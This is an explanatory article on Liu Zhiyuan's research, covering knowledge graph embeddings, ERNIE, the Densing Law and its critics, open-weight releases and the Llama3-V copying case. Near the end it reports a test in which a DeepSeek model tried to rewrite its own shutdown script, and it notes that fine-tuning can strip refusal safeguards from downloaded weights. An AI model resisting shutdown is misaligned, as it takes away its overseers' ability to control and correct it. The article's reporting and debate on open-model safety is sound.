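# Liu Zhiyuan's public views on large models, open source and AI safety

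## Who Liu Zhiyuan is, and his early case for adding knowledge to language models

Liu Zhiyuan (刘知远) is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Over about a decade he has argued that language systems need knowledge as well as text, that models should become smaller without losing ability, that AI advances through open sharing, and that developers must build in safety as models grow stronger. He made the argument about knowledge first, and later events have tested it more than the others.

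Liu received his doctorate from Tsinghua University in 2011. By June 2023 he had published more than 200 papers, according to his Tsinghua page. He supervises students in the university's language-processing laboratory. Sun Maosong, a colleague in his department, has co-authored much of the work described below. Liu also manages the open-source community OpenBMB and is co-founder and chief scientist of the company ModelBest (面壁智能).

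A large model is a neural network with many parameters, trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Chen, Liu and Sun, in *The Social Opportunities and Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), date the jump in size to 2018. Until then, language models had at most tens of millions of parameters. Google's BERT, released that year, had hundreds of millions, and OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 175 billion in 2020.

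Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which the network learns from unlabelled text. BERT learns to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, while the GPT models learn to predict each next word from the words before it. The text itself supplies the right answer, so the internet provides an almost endless supply of training examples. A shorter stage, fine-tuning, then adapts the model to a particular task. Open weights are trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Liu usually uses "open source" to mean releasing these weights, often with the code as well.

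### A laboratory, a community and a company

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, and Tsinghua founded OpenBMB (Open Lab for Big Model Base). According to its *About Us* page, Liu is the manager, and OpenBMB aims to train, tune and run models with more than 10 billion parameters faster and to lower the barriers to using them.

The OpenBMB community and the company ModelBest grew out of the laboratory, according to the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) feature *他们让汽车真正长出“大脑”* (2026). In 2020, with the academy's backing, a team that included Liu's student Zeng Guoyang trained what the newspaper calls China's first Chinese-language large model. The team had to collect its own text and, finding no suitable machine room in the country, set one up with Tsinghua's high-performance computing group. The founders launched OpenBMB first, then registered ModelBest in August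 2022 with 6 million yuan of seed money from friends. Zeng credits much of the company's success in hiring to OpenBMB's standing among academics.

ModelBest's main products are the MiniCPM models, which run on phones, cars and other devices instead of remote servers. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026) that the company raised more than 5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, at a valuation above 20 billion. On 12 August, ModelBest registered with the Shanghai securities regulator for the supervised preparation that precedes a listing on a mainland exchange. It has no controlling shareholder; the largest, a Beijing partnership, holds 16.45 per cent.

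When Liu argues that small models can match large ones, or that developers should release models openly, he is also describing the products of his company, ModelBest, and how it recruits. His case for adding knowledge to language models had no such commercial interest behind it, since his group was publishing on the subject seven years before ModelBest existed.

### Why text was not enough

*ERNIE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2019), a paper on which Liu was the corresponding author, argues that a model trained on text alone lacks something it needs to understand text. Its example is a sentence reporting that Bob Dylan wrote *Blowin' in the Wind* in 1962 and *Chronicles: Volume One* in 2004. A reader who knows that the first is a song and the second a book can conclude that Dylan is both a songwriter and an author. A program that has not encountered either title can extract only that someone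 wrote two things in two different years.

*Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Liu, Lin and Sun, 2023), an open-access book that Liu edited with Sun and with Lin Yankai of Renmin University, sets out the programme behind the paper. In the preface, all three write that "a deep understanding of natural language requires rich human knowledge", and the whole third part of the book is about that idea. The work is a loop in which researchers turn a store of facts into numbers, use the numbers to guide a language model, and then use the model to find new facts in text and add them to the store.

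In the mid-2010s there were good reasons to add knowledge to language models. Neural networks then needed large sets of labelled examples for every task and often learned shortcuts from them, and nobody could go into a network and correct a mistaken fact. People had already spent decades recording facts in structured form. Liu's group drew on encyclopaedic databases and on HowNet, a dictionary that breaks the meanings of words into minimal units called sememes. Its inventor, Dong Zhendong, worked on it for about 30 years.

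### Facts as movements in space

Such facts are usually stored in a knowledge graph as triples of head, relation and tail, such as (Beijing, capital of, China). A neural network computes with numbers, so it cannot use these triples directly. Knowledge graphs are also incomplete, and a good numerical representation can help fill in the missing facts.

Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, offered a simple translation in 2013 under the name TransE. Every entity gets a vector, meaning a list of numbers that fixes its position in a space, and every relation gets one too. The method asks that for each true triple

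head + relation ≈ tail.

The relation is thus a movement from the head to the tail. Training starts from random vectors. The program takes a true triple and makes a false one by swapping the head or the tail for a random entity. A triple's error is the distance between head + relation and tail. The program adjusts the vectors until the true triple's error is smaller than the false one's by a set margin. It can then propose missing facts, for example by adding "capital of" to Beijing and finding the nearest entity.

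TransE works well when each head has one tail, but it breaks down when a head has many. Suppose, using invented coordinates, that Shakespeare is at (1, 3) and the relation "wrote" is the movement (3, 0), which leads to (4, 3). If *Hamlet* is at (4, 1) and *Macbeth* at (4, 5), each misses that point by 2. Training can remove both errors only by giving the two plays the same coordinates. The relation "set in" should then lead from *Hamlet* to Denmark and from *Macbeth* to Scotland, but the same movement from the same starting point can lead to only one place.

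Liu's group answered with TransR, which Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Learning Entity and Relation Embeddings for Knowledge Graph Completion*, published in 2015, again with Liu as corresponding author. Each relation r gets its own matrix M, which projects entities into a space specific to that relation before the movement takes place. The error of a triple becomes

‖hM + r − tM‖²,

where h, r and t are the vectors of head, relation and tail. In the example, let the matrix for "wrote" keep only the first coordinate. Shakespeare becomes 1, both plays become 4, and a movement of 3 fits both exactly. Let the matrix for "set in" keep only the second coordinate, so that *Hamlet* becomes 1 and *Macbeth* 5. If Denmark's second coordinate is 3 and Scotland's is 7, a movement of 2 fits both again. The plays agree where authorship is concerned and still occupy different places in the main space.

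Lin and colleagues tested this on a subset of Freebase, a public database of general facts, with 14,951 entities. The program ranked all of them as candidates for a missing tail, and succeeded if the right one came in the top ten. On one-to-many relations, TransE succeeded 19.7 per cent of the time and TransR 38.4 per cent. TransH, a rival method from 2014 that projects entities onto a plane for each relation, did slightly better than TransR, at 39.8 per cent. Across all kinds of relation, however, TransR did best, at 68.7 per cent, against 64.4 for TransH and 47.1 for TransE.

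### ERNIE: putting the vectors into a language model

The 2019 model, ERNIE, combined this line of work with BERT. Baidu gave a different model the same name that spring, which the Tsinghua team says was a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues took about 5 million entities and 24 million triples from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and computed a vector of 100 numbers for each entity. They used TransE rather than the group's own TransR, so in principle the vectors also blurred one-to-many facts.

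A separate program then finds the names in a text and links each to its entry in the graph. ERNIE's lower six layers process the words just as BERT does. Each of the upper six combines the vector of each linked word with that of its entity. The layer multiplies the two vectors by separate learned matrices, adds the results, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. From the output, it computes a new word vector and a new entity vector for the next layer. For words without an entity, it follows the same steps using only the word's vector.

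The team started from BERT's published parameters and trained the combined model for one pass over English Wikipedia. They kept BERT's usual training tasks and added one that made the model combine the two kinds of information. In 15 per cent of cases they hid the link between a name and its entity, and the model had to pick the right entity from those in the passage. In another 5 per cent they substituted a wrong entity, to prepare the model for mistakes by the linking program. The combined model had only about 4 million more parameters than BERT's 110 million.

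| Test | Task | BERT | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel | Name the relation between two entities | 84.89 | 88.32 |
| TACRED | The same, with many unrelated pairs | 66.00 | 67.97 |
| Open Entity | Label an entity with broad types | 73.56 | 75.56 |
| FIGER | Label an entity with fine-grained types | 52.04 | 57.19 |

The FIGER row gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. The other rows give F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both wrong answers and missed ones. On GLUE, a general collection of language tests, the two models performed about equally overall. ERNIE did better on some of the small tests, worse on others, and about the same on the big ones. The added knowledge helped on tasks about entities and did no great harm on the rest.

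The FewRel gain is the most convincing of these, because the team first removed from the graph the facts the test relies on. The FewRel score fell to 85.79 without the entity vectors at fine-tuning and to 85.62 without the special exercise, so most of the 3.4-point gain needed both. The paper does not include a version of BERT given the same extra pass over Wikipedia without entities, so some of the remaining point or so may come from the extra training. The five-point gain on FIGER is smaller than it looks, because it amounts to 29 of the test's 563 items.

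FewRel also had little training data, with 100 examples for each of 80 relations. Zhang and colleagues concluded that outside knowledge helps a model make full use of scarce labelled data. That was reasonable in 2019, but it implied that the method would be less useful if something else could make up for the scarcity.

### What larger models did to the argument

GPT-3 made up for its lack of a knowledge graph with scale. It had roughly fifteen hundred times ERNIE's parameters and could take on a new task after being given a handful of examples, and to some degree with none. Chen and colleagues themselves describe this leap, and note that GPT-3's successor, ChatGPT, reached the pass mark of the US medical licensing examination. They describe ChatGPT's later training as a way of drawing out the factual and everyday knowledge that the model had already absorbed from text. The Dylan example is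 no longer persuasive for such models, because their training text mentions the song and the book many times.

Liu's research interests shifted with the field. His biographical note in the first edition of Liu, Lin and Sun's book, from 2020, listed knowledge graphs among his interests, while his 2023 university page listed natural language processing and large pre-trained models. The preface to the book's second edition calls pre-training followed by fine-tuning "another paradigm shift" after deep learning. That edition adds a chapter on OpenBMB's tools, but it also keeps the part on knowledge and extends it with chapters on law and biomedicine.

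In their 2024 article, Chen and colleagues relate this change to a long-running dispute in computational linguistics between rationalists and empiricists. Rationalists give the machine grammar rules and explicit knowledge so that it can work out meaning precisely, while empiricists have it learn from data. Chen and colleagues credit the present success of large models mainly to the empiricists, but think that in the long run combining the two approaches may be the path to general intelligence. They picture a model that consults existing knowledge bases, uses tools, and reasons over the results.

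According to the article's statement of contributions, Chen Huimin, of Tsinghua's journalism school, chose the topic and wrote the text, while Liu and Sun helped shape the ideas and revised it. Liu is the corresponding author, so it is fair to treat the view as one he accepts. The view is also cautious. The concession to learning from data is plain, but the forecast of a union is qualified with "may" and includes neither a design nor a result that would count against it.

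The idea of consulting outside sources has held up better than ERNIE's method. ERNIE froze its entity vectors before training began, so if a fact in Wikidata changed, someone had to recompute the vectors and probably retrain the layers that used them. This gave up the main advantage of a database, that people can edit it. Retrieval-augmented generation, introduced in 2020, keeps that advantage. A search program finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model as ordinary text to use in its answer, so a corrected document takes effect at the next question. Outside sources are needed because large models still state falsehoods fluently. Chen and colleagues say this happens most in law and medicine.

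Tools extend the same principle to facts that aren't in any document. 北京青年报 describes a ModelBest in-car assistant, due on the road by the end of 2026, that runs a model inside the vehicle. After a collision, it reads fault data from the motor, battery and chassis, uses the cameras inside and outside, and within a minute assesses how serious the accident is and tells the driver what to do. A larger model on a remote server then drafts an account of who was at fault. The models' general knowledge is stored in their parameters through training on text, but the state of the particular car has to come from outside. The description comes from the company's product manager, who gives no error rates, so it is evidence of how engineers now divide the work, not of how well the system performs.

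## The claim that models can keep shrinking without losing ability

Liu's central technical claim is that the number of parameters a model needs to reach a given level of ability halves every three and a half months. The field had mostly relied on the scaling law, under which a model's performance improves regularly as its size, training data and computing power grow. Liu accepts that law but adds that developers also get steadily more ability out of each parameter, at a measurable rate. His team calls ability per parameter "capability density", and its exponential growth the Densing Law.

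### Measuring density

A model's ability has no unit, so its density has to be measured relative to other models. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), a preprint by Liu and nine co-authors from Tsinghua and ModelBest, compares each model with a family of reference models built with the same recipe. A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match it, divided by the number the model actually has. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 4.

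The team trained six sizes of reference model, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on the text they had used for ModelBest's MiniCPM-3-4B. Each size got between 10 and 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Models this small score little better than chance on hard tests, so the team could not plot scores against size directly. They used loss instead, which is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability and falls smoothly long before test scores move. The curve they fitted was

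L = a/N^α + b/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fit supplies the other four values.

A separate curve converts loss into test scores. For this the team used larger, well-trained MiniCPM-3 models and snapshots from their training. The curve is S-shaped, flat at chance level when loss is high and flat again near the top score when loss is low. With both curves in hand, they could work backwards from any model's test score to a loss, and from the loss to a size:

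N = (a / (L − b/D₀^β))^(1/α).

Here D₀ is fixed at 1 trillion tokens. Dividing this N by the model's real size gives its density.

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open base models, meaning models that have been through pre-training but not fine-tuning, starting with Meta's Llama-1 of February 2023. The five tests were MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), BBH (logic puzzles), MATH, and two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Llama-1 had a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached 3. Through the densest models at each date the team drew the line

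ln(ρ) = At + B,

where ρ is the highest density so far and t the time in days. A came out at about 0.007, so density doubles every ln(2)/0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months.

For example, in February 2024 the team's own MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B, a French model released four months earlier, with about 35 per cent of its parameters. The fitted line predicts about 40 per cent for a four-month gap.

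The estimated doubling time was about eight months in mid-2024 and 3.3 months in the preprint. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (2025). Doubling every 3.5 months means growth of 2^(12/3.5), or roughly 10.8-fold, in a year, compared with 2.8-fold for doubling every eight months.

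The preprint attributes the growth largely to more and better training text. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Compressing a large model usually does not make it denser. The team checked several models made by pruning (removing parameters) or distillation (training a small model on a large one's outputs), and only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its parent. They suspect that the others were trained too little after compression.

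### Why Liu wants denser models

In an interview with Tencent in December 2025, Liu argued that China's shortage of computing power makes ability per parameter especially valuable there. He also argued that AI has to be cheap if everyone is to benefit from it. The cost of running a model depends heavily on how many parameters it uses for each token, so a model half the size is much cheaper to run.

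Liu presented density as a complement to the scaling law, not a replacement for it. The scaling law describes how much a developer gains by making a model larger with a given recipe, and density describes how good the recipe is. A better recipe produces a smaller model with the same ability, or a more able model of the same size.

Liu also warned that, because of this trend, developers must recoup a model's cost within three to six months. On the published figures, a competitor can offer the same ability with half the parameters after 3.5 months and with about 30 per cent of them after six. The warning is sound for a company whose model others can match, but weaker for the developer of the most capable model, who can charge for work that no smaller model can yet do.

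Liu conceded in the same interview that the trend depends on continued investment and is not a law of nature, and that nobody can yet measure a model's total intelligence. The comparison with Moore's Law, the decades-long doubling of components on a chip, fits here because that trend also lasted only as long as an industry paid for it. Xiao and colleagues expect density to keep growing "for a considerable period", but their argument is that the benefits of AI will keep attracting money.

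### How much the doubling time depends on the method

The largest reference model had 0.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 50 billion tokens. To give Gemma-2-9B a density of 3, the team had to extrapolate the curve to 27 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, more than thirty times the size and about twenty times the data. They checked the link between loss and scores, and it correctly predicted the results of two models with tens of billions of parameters. The preprint has no comparable check of the link between size and loss.

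Using a different reference family would not necessarily change the doubling time. If every effective size came out three times larger, density would be three times higher throughout, but its doubling time would stay the same. If the other family improved more slowly with size, though, the same gain in score would mean a larger increase in effective size, and density would seem to double faster. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the growth rate depends on both the reference models and the tests.

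The formula for N has a further weakness. The reference model is trained on at most 1 trillion tokens, so even an infinitely large one would keep a loss of b/D₀^β. As a real model's estimated loss approaches that floor, its effective size goes to infinity. A small model can get close to the floor simply by training on far more text than the reference, such as 15 trillion tokens. Part of what looks like density therefore comes from spending more on training to save on running costs. This practice has become common. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. A phone maker still gets a better small model, but the result is weaker evidence of progress in method.

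A more familiar problem is that leaked test questions can inflate a model's measured density. Suppose that doubling the reference model's size adds three points to a score. A model that gains three points because its training text included the questions then appears twice as dense, which amounts to three and a half months of progress. If leakage has grown over the years, it has inflated the measured growth rate as well as the density figures. The team left out fine-tuned models partly for this reason. They concede that many developers now mix fine-tuning data into pre-training, and that some models are over-optimized for the tests. They propose using newly written tests.

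### Facts take up room

The clearest limit on the claim is stored knowledge. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) distinguishes skills such as reasoning, which better training can fit into fewer parameters, from isolated facts, which a model either has stored or lacks. Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. GPT-5 generated 401 of them, and most of the rest came from Wikidata and databases of researchers. The easiest questions are about things like capital cities, and the hardest are about the research fields of little-cited computer scientists.

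Among 93 open models, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count. Li then compared newer models with older ones of the same size. If the Densing Law held for such facts, accuracy at a fixed size should rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

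In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reran Li's analysis, flagged 131 of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, and found that the code did not score models as Li's paper described. Li's estimates of the size of closed models largely failed to hold up once these faults were corrected, but the finding about time held up in every check they made. They conclude that this finding refutes the Densing Law for rare facts but not in general, because the law was never meant to cover rare facts. That is fair, although Xiao and colleagues describe MMLU, one of the law's five tests, as a test of "knowledge-intensive tasks".

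Storage capacity partly limits how far models can shrink. According to studies that Li cites, a model can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 930 billion parameters could hold about 1.9 trillion bits. A model with 8 billion would need more than 200 bits per parameter to hold as much, but a parameter usually occupies 16 bits or fewer. Better training cannot close that gap. A small model has to look up the facts it cannot store, which fits Liu's earlier view that language systems need a source of knowledge outside the text they learned from.

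### What other researchers have estimated

Most independent work measures how fast the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls, which is a different quantity from density. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training tokens. If developers cut parameters 10.8-fold and keep tokens the same, compute also falls 10.8-fold. If they cut tokens in proportion, compute falls about 116-fold, and if they raise tokens 10.8-fold, it does not fall at all. Similar figures for density and training efficiency therefore only weakly confirm each other.

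The estimates vary widely. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* put the halving time at eight months, with a range of 5 to 14. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, found faster gains that were broadly consistent with earlier work. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covered only models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated gains of 16- to 60-fold a year. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gave a personal best guess of about tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

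| Source | What falls | Factor per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published Densing Law | Parameters | 10.8 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Training compute | about 3 | 8 months |
| MIRI, 2025 | Training compute | 16 to 60 | 2 to 2.9 months |
| Ho, 2026 | Training compute | about 10 | 3.6 months |

Prices are closer to what Liu cares about. According to the preprint, the price of matching GPT-3.5 fell 267-fold between December 2022 and August 2024, but that figure includes cheaper hardware, better serving software and price competition. Gundlach and colleagues, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), tried to remove such effects by using only open models and adjusting for falling hardware prices. The remaining price drop was about threefold a year. It should have been larger if parameters fell 10.8-fold a year at constant ability. The independent work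 supports rapid progress of several-fold a year, but not the specific figure of 3.5 months.

Small models may also depend on large ones. Ho thinks it plausible that much of the measured gain comes from better data, including synthetic text and distillation. Measurements of that gain usually leave out the resources used to train the larger "teacher" model. If developers stopped building very large models, small ones might improve more slowly.

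### Small models against large ones

OpenBMB's current small language model is a modest test of the claim. *MiniCPM5-1B* (2026) describes a model of 1.08 billion parameters that did better overall than three open rivals, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3.5-0.8B. Its lead was clearest in using tools, writing code and difficult reasoning. The developers ran the comparison themselves, and two of the rivals are smaller than MiniCPM5-1B while the other is only slightly larger. The results therefore show that the model is good for its size, but not that it matches much larger models. ModelBest claims more for MiniCPM-RobotManip, a robot-control model from July 2026. According to 智东西, it has 1.5 billion parameters and performs on a par with models of 3 to 4 billion.

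Models from other developers support the claim more strongly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracks the best open model that runs on a top MacBook with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best score on an index combining many tests rose from 10 in May 2024, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. Qwen3.6, with 27 billion parameters, scored 46, one point less than DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion. But DeepSeek's model uses only 13 billion parameters for each token, so running it does not take ten times as much computation.

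Some of that rise comes from models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models save memory but use more computation on each question. Xiao and colleagues accept that, as such reasoning becomes more important, density should be based on the computation a model uses to answer rather than on its parameters.

None of the five tests behind the Densing Law involves hours of connected work, such as finding and repairing a fault in a large program. Small mistakes accumulate over such a task, and so does the text the model must keep in memory. The article reports that generation on the MacBook slows by 30 to 50 per cent beyond about 10,000 tokens. Demanding skills may also spread more slowly. Epoch AI found that the best open models of any size trailed closed ones by four months overall in the first part of 2026, but by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

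### Can a phone match this year's best models?

Liu told 智东西 and other outlets in July 2026 that on-device models would need another one to two, or two to three, years to reach the level of that year's Claude or GPT-5.6. ModelBest's team concedes that current on-device models are fairly specialized and handle only a limited range of tasks.

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which is small enough for a good phone. The table shows how large a model at today's density would have to be to match an 8-billion-parameter model built after further progress.

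| Time from now | Density doubles every 3.5 months | Density doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 86 billion | 23 billion |
| 2 years | about 930 billion | 64 billion |
| 3 years | about 10 trillion | 181 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models. Li originally estimated that GPT-5.5, the predecessor of Liu's target, has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan got about 1.5 trillion after their corrections, but they do not trust that figure either. At the claimed rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would match a 1.5-trillion-parameter model in about 26 months and a 9.7-trillion-parameter model in about 36. Both times fall in the later part of Liu's range. An 8-billion-parameter model would match the target within one year only if the target were no more capable than an 86-billion-parameter model at today's density. If density doubled every eight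 months, matching even the 1.5-trillion-parameter model would take five years.

Past experience is more encouraging. In August 2025 Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* found that models on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent seven months earlier. Matching that performance with a phone model a quarter of the size would take two more doublings, or seven months at the claimed rate, making the total lag 13 to 19 months. Epoch AI warns that small models are more often tuned to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

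Better chips will not bring the date much closer. The preprint combines density with a doubling of computing power per dollar every 2.1 years, and the joint doubling time is 88 days, only about 11 days shorter than for density alone. Memory is a tighter constraint. Liu's forecast is plausible for reasoning, coding and tool use if density keeps doubling at the published rate, though it is more likely to come true in three years than in one. It will fail for stored facts unless the phone can consult an outside source. If the forecast comes true, the dangerous abilities of today's best models will also fit on a phone, which is relevant to the case for releasing models openly.

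### Super-scale, cloud and device

Even if the forecast comes true, models on phones will not catch up with those in data centres, because developers can apply the same improvements to large models. At the claimed rate, a model with 8 billion parameters is always about two years behind an equally dense one with 930 billion. The Densing Law therefore implies a lasting division of labour, which Liu also expects. In the July interview he predicted that intelligence would differentiate and that no single company would dominate.

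Liu also said that cloud and on-device models are designed differently. Cloud models serve many users at once, so by default they use a mixture of experts, an architecture that uses only some of its parameters for each token. This saves computation but requires memory for all the parameters, and memory is expensive on a device. Liu compares on-device models to phone chips, which use the most advanced manufacturing because space and power are limited.

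ModelBest's staff letter of August 2026, which 智东西 published in full, goes further. It is a company text, signed by Liu, the chief executive Li Dahai and the other co-founders. They write that general intelligence will divide into super-scale, cloud and device forms, as computing did. They expect the device to be the "main battlefield" because, they say, the world's devices together have more than ten times the computing power of the cloud. But that power is spread across a vast number of separate machines, and a phone cannot use the idle phones around it to solve a hard problem. The founders also write that the density curve is accelerating because models now help to improve themselves. They give no measurement of this, and the estimated doubling time lengthened from 3.3 months in the preprint to 3.5 in the published paper.

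## The case for releasing models openly

Liu's group was releasing models for anyone to download before it began making small ones. ModelBest turned to on-device models in the second half of 2023, according to 北京青年报. Liu has explained his reasons for releasing models openly mainly in June 2024, after students in the United States copied one of his team's models, and in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

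### What Liu expects from openness

Liu's broadest claim is that openness speeds up progress. In 2024 he wrote on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, that AI's rapid development relies on the worldwide sharing of algorithms, data and models, according to Global Times' *China runs to be one of top global players in AI* (2024). Two years later he told 智东西 and other outlets that open source should be a faith that flows in AI's blood, because when a team publishes its work, people everywhere can immediately continue from the most advanced point.

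Liu has also called the repeated development of basic large models in China wasteful bandwagon-following, as quoted by Yang, Hu and Wang in *98年“AI天才”、面壁智能CTO曾国洋*, a June 2024 article in the Chinese edition of the same newspaper. He wanted the country to build a platform for producing good models systematically, which he called a "lithography machine" for large models, after the machines that print chips. His example was OpenAI, which listed hundreds of contributors to ChatGPT but only 13 core members for Sora, its video model. OpenAI shared its tools inside one company, so the example supports sharing tools but doesn't show that they must be public.

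Liu's argument explains how followers catch up better than it explains who leads. The strongest models are closed and the best open ones trail them by some months, so a team that builds on open weights starts that far behind. Published ideas support his argument better than open weights do. Google described the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in an open paper in 2017, and laboratories across the field have used it since.

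Liu expects robotics to depend on open source because humanoids, robot dogs, and mechanical hands and arms all differ, and someone has to adapt a model to each. He contrasts Apple, which makes everything itself, with Android, which many manufacturers share. He says that a company without a Steve Jobs should choose the compatible route, and that ModelBest has not found one. A robot maker could also get a model's weights through a private contract, as large partners often do, so openness matters most to makers too small to negotiate one.

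Openness also makes it cheaper to start working with large models. 北京青年报 reports that the team released its early work so that more researchers could join the field. Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024) describes a chatbot for psychological support built by Xue Dong's team at the East China University of Science and Technology. The team chose open models after weighing the cost and privacy problems of closed ones.

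Finally, open release gets Chinese research noticed. Liu told Global Times that Chinese scholars had been publishing good papers for ten years, but well-known American university teams received more recognition. Anyone can try a downloadable model, whoever made it. He said that Chinese teams often had about half of the ten models trending on Hugging Face. That list measures attention more than ability. Liu compared China's position to a plateau, high and broad but short of the peak, because several key technologies of the past decade had come from the United States. He said China was still "catching up" and the gap was shrinking.

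### The Llama3-V affair

On 29 May 2024 three developers, two of them Stanford undergraduates, announced Llama3-V, a model that reads both images and text. They said it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4V and cost less than $500 to train. It soon reached the top four on Hugging Face's trending list.

Users of the code-sharing site GitHub then alerted the team behind MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an image-reading model from Tsinghua and ModelBest. Llama3-V's code looked like a reformatted version of theirs. According to ModelBest's chief executive, Li Dahai, the two models also gave very similar answers and made the same errors. Similar code alone would not have proved improper copying, because both projects started from Meta's Llama 3 and open projects often reuse code legitimately.

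The strongest evidence came from ancient texts. Liu's team had scanned the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, which date from the Warring States period (475–221 BC), and labelled them character by character to teach MiniCPM the old script. The team had never published this data. In *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model* (Sun, 2024), Liu said that Llama3-V could read the slips anyway and even made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. Separate training could hardly have produced that match, so Llama3-V most likely contained MiniCPM's weights, which anyone could download.

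Liu was an injured party, but the students did not dispute the main point. In a post they later deleted, they wrote that their architecture was "very similar" (Ramos 2024, *Stanford University Team Issues Apology Over Allegations of Copying Chinese Project*). On 4 June Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg apologized to MiniCPM's authors and took down all references to Llama3-V. They said the third developer, Mustafa Aljadery, had written the code and not answered their request for proof that it was original (Yicai, *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*). Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, publicly condemned the copying.

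Liu at first said he was "quite sure" of the plagiarism. Later in June he told Global Times that it was an isolated case and did not deserve much discussion. On Zhihu he wrote that open sharing rests on compliance with licences, trust in other contributors, and respect for earlier work. His own team had built its model on Llama 3, as he said openly and as the model's name shows, so he could not fault the students for building on someone else's model, only for hiding their source.

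The community enforced those principles in about a week, without a court. Openness made it easy to copy the model, but it also let outsiders examine both models and expose the copying. However, the students had reputations to protect. Someone who uses a downloaded model for fraud publishes nothing that others could compare, and Liu's three principles concern credit between developers, not what users do with a model.

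### What a MiniCPM release contains

OpenBMB released the weights of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, including compressed versions in several sizes. Proginn's *MiniCPM-Llama3-V-2_5* (2024), a copy of the model's documentation, also describes support for fine-tuning on only two V100 graphics processors. The code had the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work for any purpose if they keep the required notices. The weights had a separate licence that allowed free academic use, and free commercial use after registration. Newer models, such as MiniCPM4 from 2025, also have their weights under Apache 2.0.

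Practice has differed most from principle in the sharing of training data. Liu includes data in his list of things to share, but his team kept the bamboo-slip data private, which later made it possible to prove copying. The small language model MiniCPM5-1B comes closer to the ideal, with training data released alongside the weights and the code for running it.

In June 2024 Liu said the image-reading series had been downloaded about 370,000 times. By 30 June 2026 the whole MiniCPM family, covering text, images and speech, had passed 38 million downloads, according to 智东西. The two figures cover different sets of models, and one user or automated program can download a model many times, but they still show that his team's work is widely distributed.

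### Once the weights are out

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, close accounts and change the model at any time, but it has none of these controls over a downloaded copy. The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* summarizes the objection that nobody can recall, patch or switch off such a copy, and that anyone with a modest budget can remove the safeguards added in training. Fine-tuning, which a robot maker might use to adapt a model, can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

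According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a recent test by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of trials without the provider's safeguards and 12 per cent with them. Those safeguards run on the provider's server and don't come with downloaded weights. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared releasing large open models to selling nuclear weapons in a shop.

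Liu's own work on density makes this objection harder to answer. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. That cost keeps many people from using them, but if Liu's forecast for phones holds, it will do so for only a few years. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore has to consider later hardware as well as today's.

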